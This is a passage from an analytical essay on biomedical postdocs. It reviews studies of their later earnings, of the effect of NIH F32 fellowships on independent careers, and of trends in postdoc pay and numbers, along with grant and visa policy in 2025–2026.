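Respondents to the Survey of Doctorate Recipients report which of fourteen activities take up their working time, such as basic research, development, management or teaching. About three quarters of postdocs named basic research as their main activity, whatever sector they later joined. Only 10 percent of former postdocs working in industry named it. Their colleagues who skipped the postdoc had spent those early years on applied research, development and management, which industry jobs need.

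Diethorn and Marschke measured how far each person's current tasks differed from those of the first six years after the doctorate:

distance = 1 − Σ a(j)·b(j) / √(Σ a(j)² · Σ b(j)²)

Here a(j) is the share of early working time spent on task j, and b(j) is the share in the current job. They assumed that people divide their time equally among the tasks they report. The distance is 0 if the mix of tasks is the same and 1 if the two periods have no task in common. Someone who did basic and applied research as a postdoc and now does applied research, development and management has a distance of 0.59.

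Former postdocs whose tasks had not changed earned 9 percent more than people who had skipped the postdoc. This advantage shrank as their tasks changed more, and eventually became a loss. In industry, controlling for the tasks people had done in earlier jobs reduced the postdoc pay penalty by 43 to 66 percent, depending on the measure. Each year spent mainly on basic instead of applied research was associated with about 4 percent lower pay later in industry, so a five-year postdoc of this kind could lower later pay by 20 percent.

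This is good evidence that the kind of experience matters, but weaker evidence that mismatch causes the penalty. Most postdocs do basic research and few other biomedical PhDs do, so controlling for years of basic research nearly amounts to controlling for the postdoc itself. This control would shrink the estimated penalty even if companies paid former postdocs less for some other reason.

The explanation also predicts a smaller penalty in industry research jobs, but findings on this differ. Diethorn and Marschke found that the penalty in these jobs was just over half as large as in other industry jobs, and only marginally significant. Kahn and Ginther found that people who skipped the postdoc had an especially strong advantage when they did research. Part of the reason may be that Kahn and Ginther counted people as researchers if research was their main or second activity, while Diethorn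 and Marschke counted only those whose main activity was research.

Cheng's explanation, that people accept less money to do research, does not account for the industry penalty. When Diethorn and Marschke controlled for the tasks in people's current jobs, the penalty grew slightly, so former postdocs in industry were not accepting lower pay for more enjoyable work there. Cheng may still be right about why they took the postdoc.

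### Who takes a postdoc, and who is missing

None of these researchers could assign people to postdocs at random, so those who took one may already have differed from those who didn't. Postdocs appear to have stronger academic records. Kahn and Ginther found that biomedical PhDs were more likely to take a postdoc if they came from a higher-ranked department, finished faster or had worked as research assistants. Main and Wang found that engineers from highly ranked programs were also more likely to take one. If postdocs would have earned more than other PhDs in any job, the comparisons understate how much the postdoc reduced their earnings.

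Diethorn and Marschke estimate that the earnings penalty for former postdocs in industry is between 15.8 and 26.2 percent. They looked at how the estimate changed as they added measured traits to the equation, then inferred how much further it would change if unmeasured traits mattered in a similar way.

That range depends on the unmeasured traits resembling the measured ones, such as age, family circumstances, graduate funding and the university that awarded the doctorate. Neither survey measures talent for managing people or interest in products, and people with these traits may be more likely to go straight to a company. If so, the penalty would be smaller than estimated. Kahn and Ginther rejected this possibility. If postdocs were simply better at academic research, they argued, they should earn more in academic research jobs off the tenure track, and they earned less. That argument no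 longer holds, because Diethorn and Marschke found that postdocs earn 16 percent more in those jobs once the postdoc is over. Kahn and Ginther had included pay from the postdoc years and sorted people by the job they held ten years after the doctorate, when only 58 percent of those who ever worked in such research jobs were in one.

Main and Wang matched each engineer who planned a postdoc with others who had a similar estimated probability of planning one, based on background, funding and doctoral program. They still describe their findings as associations, because they could not observe motivation or career goals. A person who cares more about research than money might have earned less than average even without a postdoc, and the lower earnings would appear in the estimates as an effect of the postdoc.

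None of the American estimates, including the $12,002 gap, covers postdocs with foreign doctorates. For someone in that group whose alternative was a research job in a poorer country, a US postdoc may raise lifetime earnings considerably, especially if it leads to a permanent job in the United States, but it may do little for someone who returns home.

### How likely a faculty post would have to be

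Diethorn and Marschke compare a postdoc to a lottery ticket. The prize is a tenure-track research post, and the price is low pay during the postdoc plus lower pay afterward if the person ends up in a job that needs other skills. They estimate pay over the first twenty years after the doctorate, discounted at 3 percent a year. A former postdoc in industry earns $366,000 less than someone who went there directly. A former postdoc in a tenure-track research post earns another $152,000 less, which puts the winner of the lottery $518,000 behind. (For former postdocs in academia as a whole, Diethorn and Marschke give a shortfall of $740,000, though the two gaps they combine, $366,000 and $339,000, add up to $705,000.)

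In money alone, then, a postdoc does not pay for someone who could have gone into industry, even if a faculty post is certain. It pays only if the post is worth something beyond its salary. Let V be what the person would pay for its freedom, security and standing, and p the chance of getting one. Assume that the postdoc lasts five years, that everyone who fails to get a post goes into industry, and that nobody gets a post without a postdoc. The postdoc breaks even when

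p·(V − $518,000) = (1 − p)·$366,000

which gives

p = $366,000 / (V − $152,000)

The table also spreads V over the fifteen years in the post that the estimate covers, discounted at the same 3 percent.

| Value of the post beyond salary (V) | Value per year in the post | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $518,000 | $50,000 | 100% |
| $1,000,000 | $97,000 | 43% |
| $1,500,000 | $146,000 | 27% |
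| $2,000,000 | $194,000 | 20% |
| $3,000,000 | $291,000 | 13% |

With the 21 percent chance of a faculty post that Kahn and Ginther found for recent biomedical postdocs, V must be about $1.9 million, or $184,000 a year on top of the salary. Cheng reports that Stern's biologists would give up about $16,000 a year for a job that let them continue research. Stern's figure is old and does not include the value of tenure, but the gap is very large. Either many postdocs value a faculty post very highly, or they overestimate their chances, as the survey evidence suggests most do.

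Some changes to the assumptions make a postdoc more worthwhile. If the person values the work itself at $16,000 a year for five years, the chance needed at a V of $1.5 million falls from 27 to 22 percent. With the smaller industry loss that Kahn and Ginther estimated over fifteen years, it falls to 18 percent. A professor who enjoys the post for thirty years gets more from it than the table includes, and someone who would otherwise have worked in government gives up less. But biomedical postdocs worked about 10 percent more hours than industry scientists of the same age, and the calculation leaves out those extra hours.

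The odds of getting a faculty post also differ between people. A postdoc with a 50% chance needs to value the post at only about $86,000 a year beyond its salary to justify the postdoc years. One who learns in the second year that the odds are poor can leave then, and Cheng estimates that each postdoc year avoided saves about $112,000 over a career.

### Cheap labor, apprenticeship and the queue

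The estimates weaken the argument that higher earnings later make up for low postdoc pay. Most biomedical postdocs leave the tenure track, and those who go into industry do not recover the lost earnings within fifteen years. This supports Stephan's case that postdocs are cheap labor. But the earnings penalty does not show that PIs neglect training, because even a postdoc trained superbly in basic research would enter industry without experience in development or management. Postdocs' earnings also do not measure what the PI gained.

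The evidence for the apprenticeship view is stronger in academia. Former postdocs there earn more than others at the same career stage, most of all in research jobs off the tenure track. If they had merely been waiting, they would have no reason to earn more in similar work. Diethorn and Marschke found that a postdoc raised the chance of ever holding a research job in academia by 24 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a research job in industry. But the training seems to be worth most in jobs that pay badly, and Diethorn and Marschke call the postdoc, for many of the people who take one, "an apprenticeship for the wrong job". Cheng puts average pay at $71,680 in academic jobs off the tenure track and $127,469 in industry.

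Kahn and Ginther read their results as evidence of a tournament. The earnings losses fit that reading, but former postdocs with tenure-track research posts earn less than those who leave for industry, so any tournament must be for the work and the security rather than higher pay. Diethorn and Marschke found the largest industry pay penalties among people who had spent more than six years as postdocs. Both waiting and training in the wrong skills would predict that, so the length of the postdoc does not distinguish between the two explanations.

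## Whether fellowships and autonomy help postdocs become independent

The earnings studies compare postdocs with people who skipped the postdoc. If postdocs are apprentices, those with better terms should also be more likely to become independent researchers. Most of the research on this covers NIH's F32 fellowship, for which postdocs propose their own projects. Only US citizens and permanent residents can receive an F32, so this research leaves out temporary visa holders, who make up most US postdocs.

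### How economists measure independence

Economists cannot easily observe whether scientists choose their own questions, so they usually look at whether someone later wins an R01 or an equivalent NIH grant. This is a reasonable measure of funding, but it misses people who lead research at a company, abroad or on a foundation's money. It also counts a former postdoc as independent when their R01 only continues their old PI's program.

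Another test of independence is whether a researcher's work has moved away from the mentor's. According to *Exaptation* (2024), new PIs who continue a mentor's line of research may publish quickly but end up competing with the mentor, while those who start a new line face more risk and more trial and error. Publications and faculty posts are easier to count, but they measure success more than independence, since a postdoc can publish many papers based on a PI's ideas.

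### Just above and just below the funding line

Fellows would probably do better than rejected applicants even if the fellowship were useless, because NIH tries to choose the best people. Regression discontinuity gets around this. Suppose an NIH institute ranks 100 applicants by their reviewers' scores and has money for 40. Applicants 40 and 41 are almost equally good, and a slightly more generous reviewer could have reversed their order, but only one gets a fellowship. If people just above the line later do clearly better than those just below it, the fellowship is probably the reason.

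Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, applied this method to F32 applications from 1980 to 2000. They found that a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20 percent.

The working paper behind that article, Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, shows how they dealt with a line that NIH did not follow strictly. About 26 percent of the applicants on the right side of it ended up without a fellowship, because they declined it or the institute passed them over. Jacob and Lefgren therefore estimated two equations, shown here without their controls for background and earlier publications:

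F(i) = γ·D(i) + g(n(i)) + u(i)

Y(i) = β·F(i) + f(n(i)) + e(i)

Here n is the distance between applicant i's score and the line, and D is 1 if the score is on the right side. F is 1 if the applicant receives the fellowship, Y is the number of publications over the next five years, and u and e are errors. The smooth curves g and f allow for better-scored applicants being more likely to win and to publish anyway. The estimate of γ was 0.34, so crossing the line raised the chance of a fellowship by 34 percentage points. The estimate of β was 0.86, which is the number of extra publications due to the fellowship among applicants who got one because of their score. Multiplying the two estimates implies that people just over the line published about 0.29 more papers.

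Unsuccessful applicants published about 4.6 papers in those five years. Jacob and Lefgren also checked publications from before the application, which a fellowship cannot have affected, and found no jump at the funding line. The gain seemed to persist in years six to ten, though that estimate was less certain. Citations rose by 23 on a base of about 200, a difference that was not statistically significant.

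Fellows were also 11 percent more likely to publish at all. Part of the benefit therefore came from keeping people in research who would otherwise have left, and the rest from making continuing researchers more productive.

The evidence on later grants is weaker. In the 2007 working paper, fellows seemed to receive much more NIH money six to ten years later, but the difference disappeared once Jacob and Lefgren controlled for the application score. A separate estimate suggested fellows were more likely to win any NIH funding. Ginther and Rosenbloom say the 2011 article found that fellows later received larger grants, but the 2007 results do not support that.

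### Matching applicants with similar scores

Misty Heggeness, Donna Ginther and colleagues rejected regression discontinuity for the F32 in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* because about one decision in eight went against the order of the scores. This happened partly because program staff also weighed how well a proposal fitted their institute's priorities. The objection seems too strong. Jacob and Lefgren's method needs the chance of funding to jump at the cutoff, which it did, but it doesn't need every decision to follow the score. A better criticism is that they drew one cutoff per institute per year, while institutes decide several times a year, though a slightly misplaced cutoff should mostly make the estimate less precise.

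Heggeness and colleagues instead compared fellows with unfunded applicants who had similar scores. They used applications from 1996 to 2008, dropped the worst-scored 40 percent in each funding round, and followed people's NIH grants through 2015. The table gives the difference between the shares of fellows and unfunded applicants who won a later grant.

| Comparison | Any NIH research grant | R01 or equivalent |
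|---|---|---|
| No matching | 10.1 points | 8.2 points |
| Matched on score | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Matched on score, institute and funding round | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Matched on these and personal background | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Smaller, better-balanced sample, matched on score | 1.5 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |
| The same sample, matched on everything | 6.3 | 5.1 |

Ginther and Rosenbloom cite gains of about 7 points for any research grant and 5 for an R01. The first figure is above the published range of 4.0 to 6.3 points but within the 6.3 to 8.2 points reported in the earlier draft, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018). That draft reported a gain of 4.6 to 6.1 points for an R01.

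In the main sample, matching removes between 44 and 68 percent of the raw R01 gap, so a large part of fellows' success came from their being stronger applicants. The remaining gain is uncertain. It grows as the matching covers more traits, though one would expect better controls to shrink it. One possible reason is that matching on more traits makes the match on score looser. Because fellows had much better scores on average, looser matching would compare them with weaker applicants and overstate the fellowship's benefit. The score-only estimates in the smaller sample are close to zero, which strengthens this concern.

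Fellows' main advantage was that they were more likely to apply for grants. About 42 percent of fellows later applied for an NIH research grant, compared with 29 percent of the others. Among those who applied, 63 percent of fellows and 57 percent of the others won at least one. If fellows had applied at their actual rate but succeeded at the others' rate, 24 percent would have won a grant, compared with 16.5 percent of the others. The difference in application rates therefore accounts for about three quarters of the unmatched gap. People usually need a faculty post or something like it before they can apply, so the fellowship may have worked mostly by keeping them in positions that allowed them to apply.

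The F32 fellowship may also have helped postdocs become independent sooner without increasing the share who eventually did. People who applied in 2008 had only seven years to win a research grant, and many biomedical scientists take longer than that. The gap could shrink with longer follow-up if applicants who didn't get the fellowship caught up.

### What the unsuccessful applicants did next

Heggeness and colleagues list the usual options for someone who is turned down for an F32: a job on the mentor's research grant, a place on a university's training grant, an application to a foundation, another try at NIH, or leaving academic research. They do not count how many people chose each, and NIH could not easily have told them, at least for the older cohorts. *The Career Achievements of National Research Service Award Postdoctoral Trainees and Fellows* (Mantovani, Look and Wuerker 2006), a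 report written for NIH, explains that the agency had no easily accessible records of the postdocs whom PIs paid from research grants.

Indirect evidence suggests that most rejected fellowship applicants stayed in research, probably as postdocs on a PI's grant. More than 90 percent of all applicants in Jacob and Lefgren's data published at least one paper in the next five years, though some of those papers were by other people with the same name. New F32 applications fell from about 2,100 in 1998 to about 1,500 in 2002, while NIH's budget was doubling and PIs could pay for more postdocs. Heggeness and colleagues think that many people who would have applied took jobs on a PI's grant instead. If so, postdocs treated the two as substitutes, and someone who was denied a fellowship would probably have taken a job on a grant.

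Some of the people without F32 fellowships had turned them down. Torres, Jakowlew and colleagues report in *The Picture is Rosier than We Think* that the National Cancer Institute offered 274 F32s between 2012 and 2016 and only 225 people accepted. NIH could take up to ten months to decide, and by then some applicants had another funder's fellowship or a job outside academia. Those with another fellowship make the group without F32s look more successful, which hides some of the F32's benefit, while those who left academia make that group look less successful.

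The F32 studies therefore mostly compare two kinds of postdoc and provide little evidence about the value of doing a postdoc at all. A fellowship could be better than a job on a PI's grant even if both left people worse off financially than going straight to a company, as Kahn and Ginther's earnings results suggest postdocs do for most biomedical PhDs.

### Supervision, topics and mentors

Differences in autonomy among postdocs without fellowships might show more directly whether freedom matters. The 2024 study by Kahn and MacGarvie comes closest to this comparison. It found that visa holders were supervised more closely than citizens and less often developed their own research agendas. This fits the idea that postdocs become independent by working independently, but the same pattern could arise if visa holders avoid risky projects because losing their job could mean leaving the country.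 Visa holders also cannot use an F32 to leave a controlling PI.

*Rethinking postdoc careers through the science of science* (Youyou and Feng, 2025) discusses a study by Yueran Duan and colleagues that used data from a professional networking site to follow about 45,000 people in 19 disciplines. Publishing a highly cited paper as a postdoc was associated with a rise in the chance of getting a faculty post from below 60 percent to above 65 percent, even for people who already had a strong paper from their doctorate. Both figures are far above the 17 to 31 percent that Andalib and colleagues estimated for US-trained postdocs. The networking data probably overrepresent people who succeeded.

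Duan and colleagues measured the success of postdocs who became faculty by their citations two to five years into the job. Those who had moderately changed their topic between the doctorate and the postdoc scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than those who had not. If citations followed a bell curve, the average person who changed topic would rank above about 70 percent of those who did not. Very large changes were less useful. Moving to another country was associated with a smaller gain of 0.14 standard deviations, and moving to a top-ten university was associated with almost no gain.

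Changing topic might help because it teaches a postdoc something new. But postdocs who change topic successfully may be more capable to begin with, and this part of the study leaves out people who tried and failed to get a faculty post. The finding on moves abroad does not contradict Kahn and MacGarvie's, because a foreign postdoc may gain new methods and contacts while having less freedom than a citizen in the same laboratory.

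According to The Scientist, Duan and colleagues showed that mentorship and stable funding matter too. Youyou and Feng describe no such result, and their evidence on mentors comes from an older study, *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018). Postdocs in that study were more likely to get an independent research position if their postdoc mentor was older and had trained more people. They were also more likely to get one if their own publications resembled the postdoc mentor's, but less likely if their doctoral and postdoc mentors worked on very similar topics.

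This complicates the case for autonomy. The postdocs who got independent positions were often those who learned a second mentor's approach thoroughly and could combine it with their first mentor's. Working closely on a PI's problems need not prevent independence, provided the problems are new to the postdoc. Some of the resemblance between a postdoc's work and the mentor's may come from papers they wrote together, and if so, it partly measures how much they published.

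Outcomes also varied with the mentor among people who had the same award. Levitt (2010), in *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*, followed the F32 fellows of one NIH institute from 1992–94 through 2009. According to Heggeness and colleagues, women were more likely than men to leave research careers, and women whose mentors had more highly cited papers were more likely to win an NIH grant. Fellows with strong mentors may have learned more, or the mentors may have chosen stronger fellows.

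### Freedom, prestige or better applicants

Fellows might do better because they had more freedom, because the award impressed hiring committees, or because they were better to begin with. The matching shows that their initial advantage explains much of the raw difference in grants. It probably doesn't explain the extra publications Jacob and Lefgren found among fellows, since the applicants they compared had nearly equal scores and similar earlier records.

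Prestige should matter most when a committee is choosing someone. Heggeness and colleagues report that young scientists believe highly ranked universities prefer people who have won their own awards. If that is right, an F32 would help its holder get a faculty post and so apply for an R01, which roughly matches the grant data. But prestige does not easily explain why fellows published more within five years, while many of them were still postdocs. A secure salary or more control over their time better explains that.

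More freedom should also let fellows change direction. Jacob and Lefgren measured how much applicants published in the same journals as their institute's other grant holders. In a simple comparison with controls, fellows moved about 9 percent further toward those journals, though the estimate based on the funding line was too uncertain to confirm this. Even if the shift is real, moving toward the funder's field may not reflect more freedom. F32 applicants also need a sponsor, and reviewers judge the sponsor and the laboratory along with the proposal. So fellows probably have more say over their projects than postdocs on research grants, but many still work on something close to the PI's program.

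Writing the proposal may also teach applicants something, as Heggeness and colleagues suggest. But the rejected applicants wrote proposals too, so this cannot explain why the winners did better, and comparing the two groups does not measure any benefit from it.

A stipend from outside the PI's grant is probably not enough to make postdocs independent. Mantovani and colleagues compared people who held NIH fellowships between 1975 and 1992 with trainees on universities' NIH training grants. The trainees were on the same NIH pay scale as fellows and did not depend on a PI's research grant, yet they did no better at winning R01s than people whose fellowship applications had failed. Unlike fellows, they had not proposed their own projects or won a competitive national award, so freedom and prestige are both possible explanations for any advantage fellows had. Fellows had also finished their doctorates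 faster, which suggests they were stronger from the start.

Heggeness and colleagues did not test which part of the fellowship mattered. A trial could separate freedom from prestige by randomly assigning applicants near the funding line to an F32, a job on a PI's grant with a written guarantee of time for their own project, or an ordinary job on a grant. If the postdocs with guaranteed time did as well as those with the F32, freedom would be the better explanation.

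### If every postdoc had a fellowship

Heggeness and colleagues recommend more fellowships, as did NIH's workforce group and the National Academies. NIH awarded only 1,487 F32 fellowships in 2008, while about 30,000 postdocs worked on NIH research grants in 2017, according to Ginther and Rosenbloom. Results for applicants near the funding line may not apply to thousands of others whom reviewers would have scored much lower.

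The larger problem is that some of the benefit may come at other postdocs' expense. Suppose 1,000 postdocs compete for 200 faculty posts, and 100 of them have fellowships. If 25 of the fellows get posts, the other 900 postdocs share the remaining 175, a success rate of 19.4 percent. The fellowship seems to add 5.6 percentage points. But if all 1,000 had fellowships, the success rate would be 20 percent, and universities would have hired nobody extra. The same applies to R01s, since NIH's budget largely determines how many it can award.

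If every postdoc had a fellowship, the award would no longer set anyone apart, so any benefit from prestige would disappear. Freedom could still lead to better training or more original research, even if no more postdocs became professors. The gain in publications might also remain, except where fellows published more only because they stayed in research while others left.

Jacob and Lefgren think the total benefit of fellowships is probably larger than their estimate. They compare a fellowship only with the next best option, but new fellowships also help people who do not win one, by adding training places. They admit that their method cannot measure the effect of changing total funding. After the NIH budget doubled, Hur and colleagues found that postdocs lasted longer but productivity changed little. This is a discouraging precedent, but most of that money went to PIs' grants, so it does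 not show what fellowships would have done. In the queue model, adding postdocs without adding posts mostly increases the number of people who eventually give up.

NIH could avoid lengthening the queue for faculty posts by converting existing jobs on research grants into fellowships. Heggeness and colleagues put the cost of a two-year fellowship at about $120,000. At their gain of 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points, NIH would spend $2.6 million to $4.6 million on fellowships for each additional R01 winner if every fellowship were an extra job. If each fellowship replaced a salary that NIH was already paying through a PI's grant, the extra cost would be small. PIs would lose some control over the people doing their experiments, and the number of faculty posts would stay the same. The gains would have to come from more original research or better careers outside universities, and neither F32 study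 measured those.

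## What happened when postdocs became scarcer and better paid

The number of US postdocs fell by 5 percent between 2019 and 2022, and in 2024 NIH raised its entry stipend by 8 percent. The three views of the job imply different responses from PIs and postdocs.

If postdocs are cheap labor, PIs should respond to higher pay by hiring fewer of them and more students or staff scientists. If postdocs are apprentices, the response depends on how much each PI was gaining. In the earlier example of two postdocs on $70,000, the PI gained nothing from the trained one and $30,000 from the untrained one. After a $5,000 raise, the PI would lose money on the trained postdoc but still gain from the untrained one, so the PIs who train well would have the most reason to cut jobs or training. If postdocs are waiting for faculty posts, a raise should attract more of them and lead fewer to give up.

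Pay and the number of postdocs could also rise together. If universities hold pay down by copying the same scale, some PIs will have jobs that no suitable candidate wants at that pay, and a higher scale would help fill them.

### How much pay rose

In NIH (2023), a working group that advised the agency's director on postdocs reviewed the outcomes of earlier reforms. A 2012 group had asked for an entry stipend of $42,000, which NIH adopted in 2014. The stipend passed $50,000 after the government revised its overtime rules in 2016. The 2023 group asked for at least $70,000 in 2024, with increases for inflation afterward, but NIH paid less.

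| Fiscal year | NRSA entry stipend | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $56,484 | |
| 2024 | $61,008 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | $62,652 | 2.7% |
| 2026 | $63,480 | 1.3% |

NIH's *Notice of Fiscal Policies in Effect for FY 2026* (2026) describes the latest raise as about 2 percent, but the entry stipend rose by less. Postdocs with one year of experience get the same $63,480 as new ones, according to Seger (2026) in *News from NIH*. In response to the working group, NIH said it would try to reach $70,000 within five years. Getting there by 2029 would take raises of about 3.3 percent a year. The Transmitter calculates that the $10,000 NIH paid in the mid-1970s was worth about $64,000 in early 2025, so the 2026 stipend is still worth no more.

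Unions won higher pay. Postdocs at the University of Washington earn at least $68,460, and a December 2024 contract for postdocs in NIH's own laboratories set a base salary of $68,544. Entry pay at the University of California is now about $71,500. The NIH contract also gives postdocs the right to a 40-hour week, with some flexibility, and lets them spend at least 10 percent of their time on professional development. The limit on hours may matter more to PIs than the salary, because a postdoc who works 2,000 hours a year instead of 2,650 costs about a third more per hour at the same pay.

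### The decline came before the raise

NCSES's *Distribution of postdoctoral appointees across science, engineering, and health fields* gives the number of postdocs each fall.

| Year | All fields | Biological and biomedical sciences | Clinical medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 64,733 | 21,781 | 16,100 |
| 2019 | 66,247 | 21,847 | 16,650 |
| 2020 | 65,681 | 21,902 | 16,287 |
| 2021 | 63,328 | 20,245 | 15,561 |
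| 2022 | 62,750 | 19,585 | 15,630 |
| 2023 | 65,850 | 19,520 | 16,393 |
| 2024 | 69,877 | 20,234 | 17,919 |

The shortage lasted longer in the biological sciences than across all fields. The biological sciences still had 7 percent fewer postdocs in 2024 than in 2017, though this comparison is approximate because NCSES moved some fields between categories in 2020. Clinical medicine had 11 percent more postdocs in 2024 than in 2017.

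The pandemic explains part of the dip. NIH's working group found that most of the decline between 2020 and 2021 came from a fall in the number of foreign postdocs. That number later rose again. According to NCSES, there were 2.5 percent fewer postdocs who were citizens or permanent residents in 2024 than in 2020, so temporary visa holders account for all of the net growth since then. The recovery began in 2023, before NIH's 8 percent raise, so the raise probably did not cause much of it.

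### Why PIs had more grants and fewer postdocs

The number of biomedical postdocs fell by 7 percent from 2017 while the number of R01 grants rose by 31 percent, and the pandemic cannot explain this. According to Ginther and Rosenbloom, biomedical doctorates rose by 7 percent and the number of faculty by 2 percent over the same period. More grants and more new PhDs should both have increased the number of postdocs.

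According to NIH's records of who worked on its grants, the number of postdocs on research grants fell by about 1,100, from 30,000, between 2017 and 2022, and the number of staff scientists fell by 353. The number of graduate students rose by 5,300, and the number of PIs by almost 8,700. Students spent an average of six months a year on a project, postdocs seven, and staff scientists just over five. At those averages, the grants lost about 640 years of postdocs' work and 150 of staff scientists' work but gained 2,650 years of students' work, so PIs as a group had more help than before.

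Principal investigators may have chosen students over postdocs to make their grants go further. Ginther and Rosenbloom consider this possible, but the timing fits poorly. The average R01 grew in real terms until 2020, and the large raises for postdocs came after the decline. Senior postdocs had not become more expensive relative to new ones either. A fifth-year postdoc's stipend was 14 percent above a first-year's in 2017 and 13 percent above it in 2024. Demand for postdocs may have mattered more after 2020, when the real value of the average R01 fell sharply and the number of postdocs on NIH grants dropped.

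The other possibility is that fewer people wanted to be postdocs. New PhDs in the biological and health sciences who took jobs outside academia had a median starting salary of about $90,000, while the NIH postdoc stipend was $56,484. Among new life science PhDs with definite plans, the share taking a job instead of a postdoc rose from 37.3 percent in 1992 to 46.9 percent in 2021. Applications for F32 fellowships fell from 2,284 in 2012 to 1,438 in 2022 and 1,188 in 2023, although the success rate stayed just under 30 percent. Postdoc applications also fell in the United Kingdom and the European Union, where NIH's pay scale does not apply.

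Jakob Voigts, who opened a neuroscience laboratory at Janelia in 2022, told The Transmitter that he had hardly any applicants with a quantitative background. More began to apply as the technology industry weakened. Investors made a record 751 venture capital deals in biopharmaceutical companies in 2021 and probably fewer than 250 in 2024, so the competition for new PhDs has eased.

F32 applications probably fell after 1998 because PIs with new grants hired people who would otherwise have applied. That is unlikely to explain the later decline, because the number of postdocs on research grants fell after 2017. If PIs had only been cutting jobs, each opening would have drawn more applicants, but Voigts saw fewer. Ginther and Rosenbloom conclude that supply mattered more by the late 2010s, and the evidence supports them. It also weakens Stephan's explanation that pay is low because PIs can fill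 these jobs anyway. That was true when companies were hiring fewer biologists and became less true when they hired more.

### Grants since 2025

The latest federal count of postdocs is from fall 2024, so it predates the Trump administration's changes to grants and visas. NIH figures give an early indication of what PIs can afford.

NIH used to promise a grant for four or five years and pay it one year at a time. In 2025 it began paying many more grants in full at the start. Suppose an agency has $10 million a year, and each grant costs $500,000 a year for five years. If it pays yearly, it can keep 20 grants running and start four new ones a year. If it switches to paying in full, each new grant costs $2.5 million at once, while the agency still owes yearly payments on the old ones.

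| Year after the switch | New grants | Grants running |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 9 | 4 | 20 |

The agency spends the same amount every year, but for a time laboratories have 40 percent fewer grants to pay postdocs from. NIH made a smaller change. From June 2025, half of its remaining money for new and renewed project grants had to go to grants paid in full up front (NIH 2026). NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that the number of new and renewed R01-equivalent grants fell from 7,000 to 5,471, while total spending on such grants rose 4 percent. Applicants' success rate fell from 18.7 to 13.0 percent, partly because applications rose 12 percent. Congress then barred NIH from spending more on up-front payments in 2026 than it had in 2025. According to AAMC's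 *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026), NIH kept using them regularly in the first two-thirds of the 2026 fiscal year.

NIH also canceled grants that were already running, which it had done fewer than six times between 2012 and January 2025. Gaulin, in Lab Manager, describes a study that counted 2,291 terminations between February and August 2025, worth $2.45 billion, and found higher termination rates among some groups, including postdocs. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) reports a total of 1,392 terminated grants, with $539 million unspent, as of April 2026. The government later restored many grants, which probably explains much of the difference.

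CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined* (2026) reports that the number of NIH-funded PIs fell 4 percent in 2025, the first decline in a decade. There were 3,705 people on NIH fellowships, down from a peak of 4,324 in 2021.

A proposed limit on grants per PI could spread the money more widely. NIH asked for comments on a cap of two, three or four project grants, and reported on the responses in August 2026 in *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap*. R&D World's *NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others* reports NIH's estimate that a two-grant cap would let it fund 5,230 more PIs, a three-grant cap 3,020 and a four-grant cap 1,900. The article also says a four-grant cap could free up to $3.5 billion. At the average project grant of $675,426, that would pay for about 5,200 grants, so the figure probably applies to the two-grant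 cap.

Only 10.7 percent of PIs held three or more such grants in 2025. A cap would probably move postdocs from large groups to small ones, where an extra postdoc may add more and the PI has more time for each. A study that Ginther coauthored and NIH cited found that junior scientists were less likely to win funding or tenure as teams grew. But she told R&D World that a small laboratory is "one grant cancellation away from closing", so its postdocs would have less secure jobs.

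### Visas and the cost of leaving

Most foreign postdocs hold J-1 visas, which let them stay for as long as their program lasts. A government rule would have limited stays to fixed periods of up to four years, but a federal judge blocked it on September 14, 2026, the day before it was due to take effect (National Law Review, *Immigration and the Health Care Workforce*, 2026). Many biomedical postdocs last longer than four years and would have needed extensions.

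Universities also hire postdocs on H-1B work visas. In September 2025 the government imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications. The Scientist's *H-1B Visa Restrictions Will Hurt America's Research Potential, Experts Say* (2026) describes the fee as a de facto pause on university recruiting. Texas and Florida froze new H-1B hiring at public universities in early 2026. Since an appeals court ruling in July, the government has not been allowed to collect the fee. According to National Law Review's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026), it has proposed a new fee of $103,265 that would not apply to employers exempt from the annual visa cap, which include universities but not most companies.

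This could keep foreign postdocs in the job for longer, because the companies that might otherwise hire them would have to pay the fee. BioSpace's *As H-1B visa changes keep coming, biopharmas adjust hiring approach* reports that companies entered 38.5 percent fewer people in the 2027 visa lottery than in the previous one, and that many stayed out because they expected to pay the earlier fee. In the queue model, fewer exits to industry mean a longer queue. A separate proposal would end the 60 days that H-1B workers have to find a new employer after losing a job. A postdoc on that visa would then lose legal status on the day the job ended, making it even harder to disagree with a PI.

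Visa policy could reduce the number of people who come while making it easier to keep those already in the country on low pay. If postdoc numbers fall in the next counts, it will be hard to separate the effect of visas from that of PIs' shortage of grants. Unfilled jobs would point to visas, and a surplus of applicants would point to grants.

### Five reforms

The 2012 working group and another in 2018 wanted higher stipends partly to reduce PIs' demand for postdocs, which assumes that postdocs were too cheap. By 2023 NIH was worried about a shortage, and the new group wanted better pay to make the job attractive. It also expected NIH to support fewer postdocs as a result, and welcomed that as a way to improve their training. Ubadah Sabbagh, a member of the group, told The Transmitter that it was paradoxical to respond to a decline in postdocs with a plan that meant supporting fewer of them.

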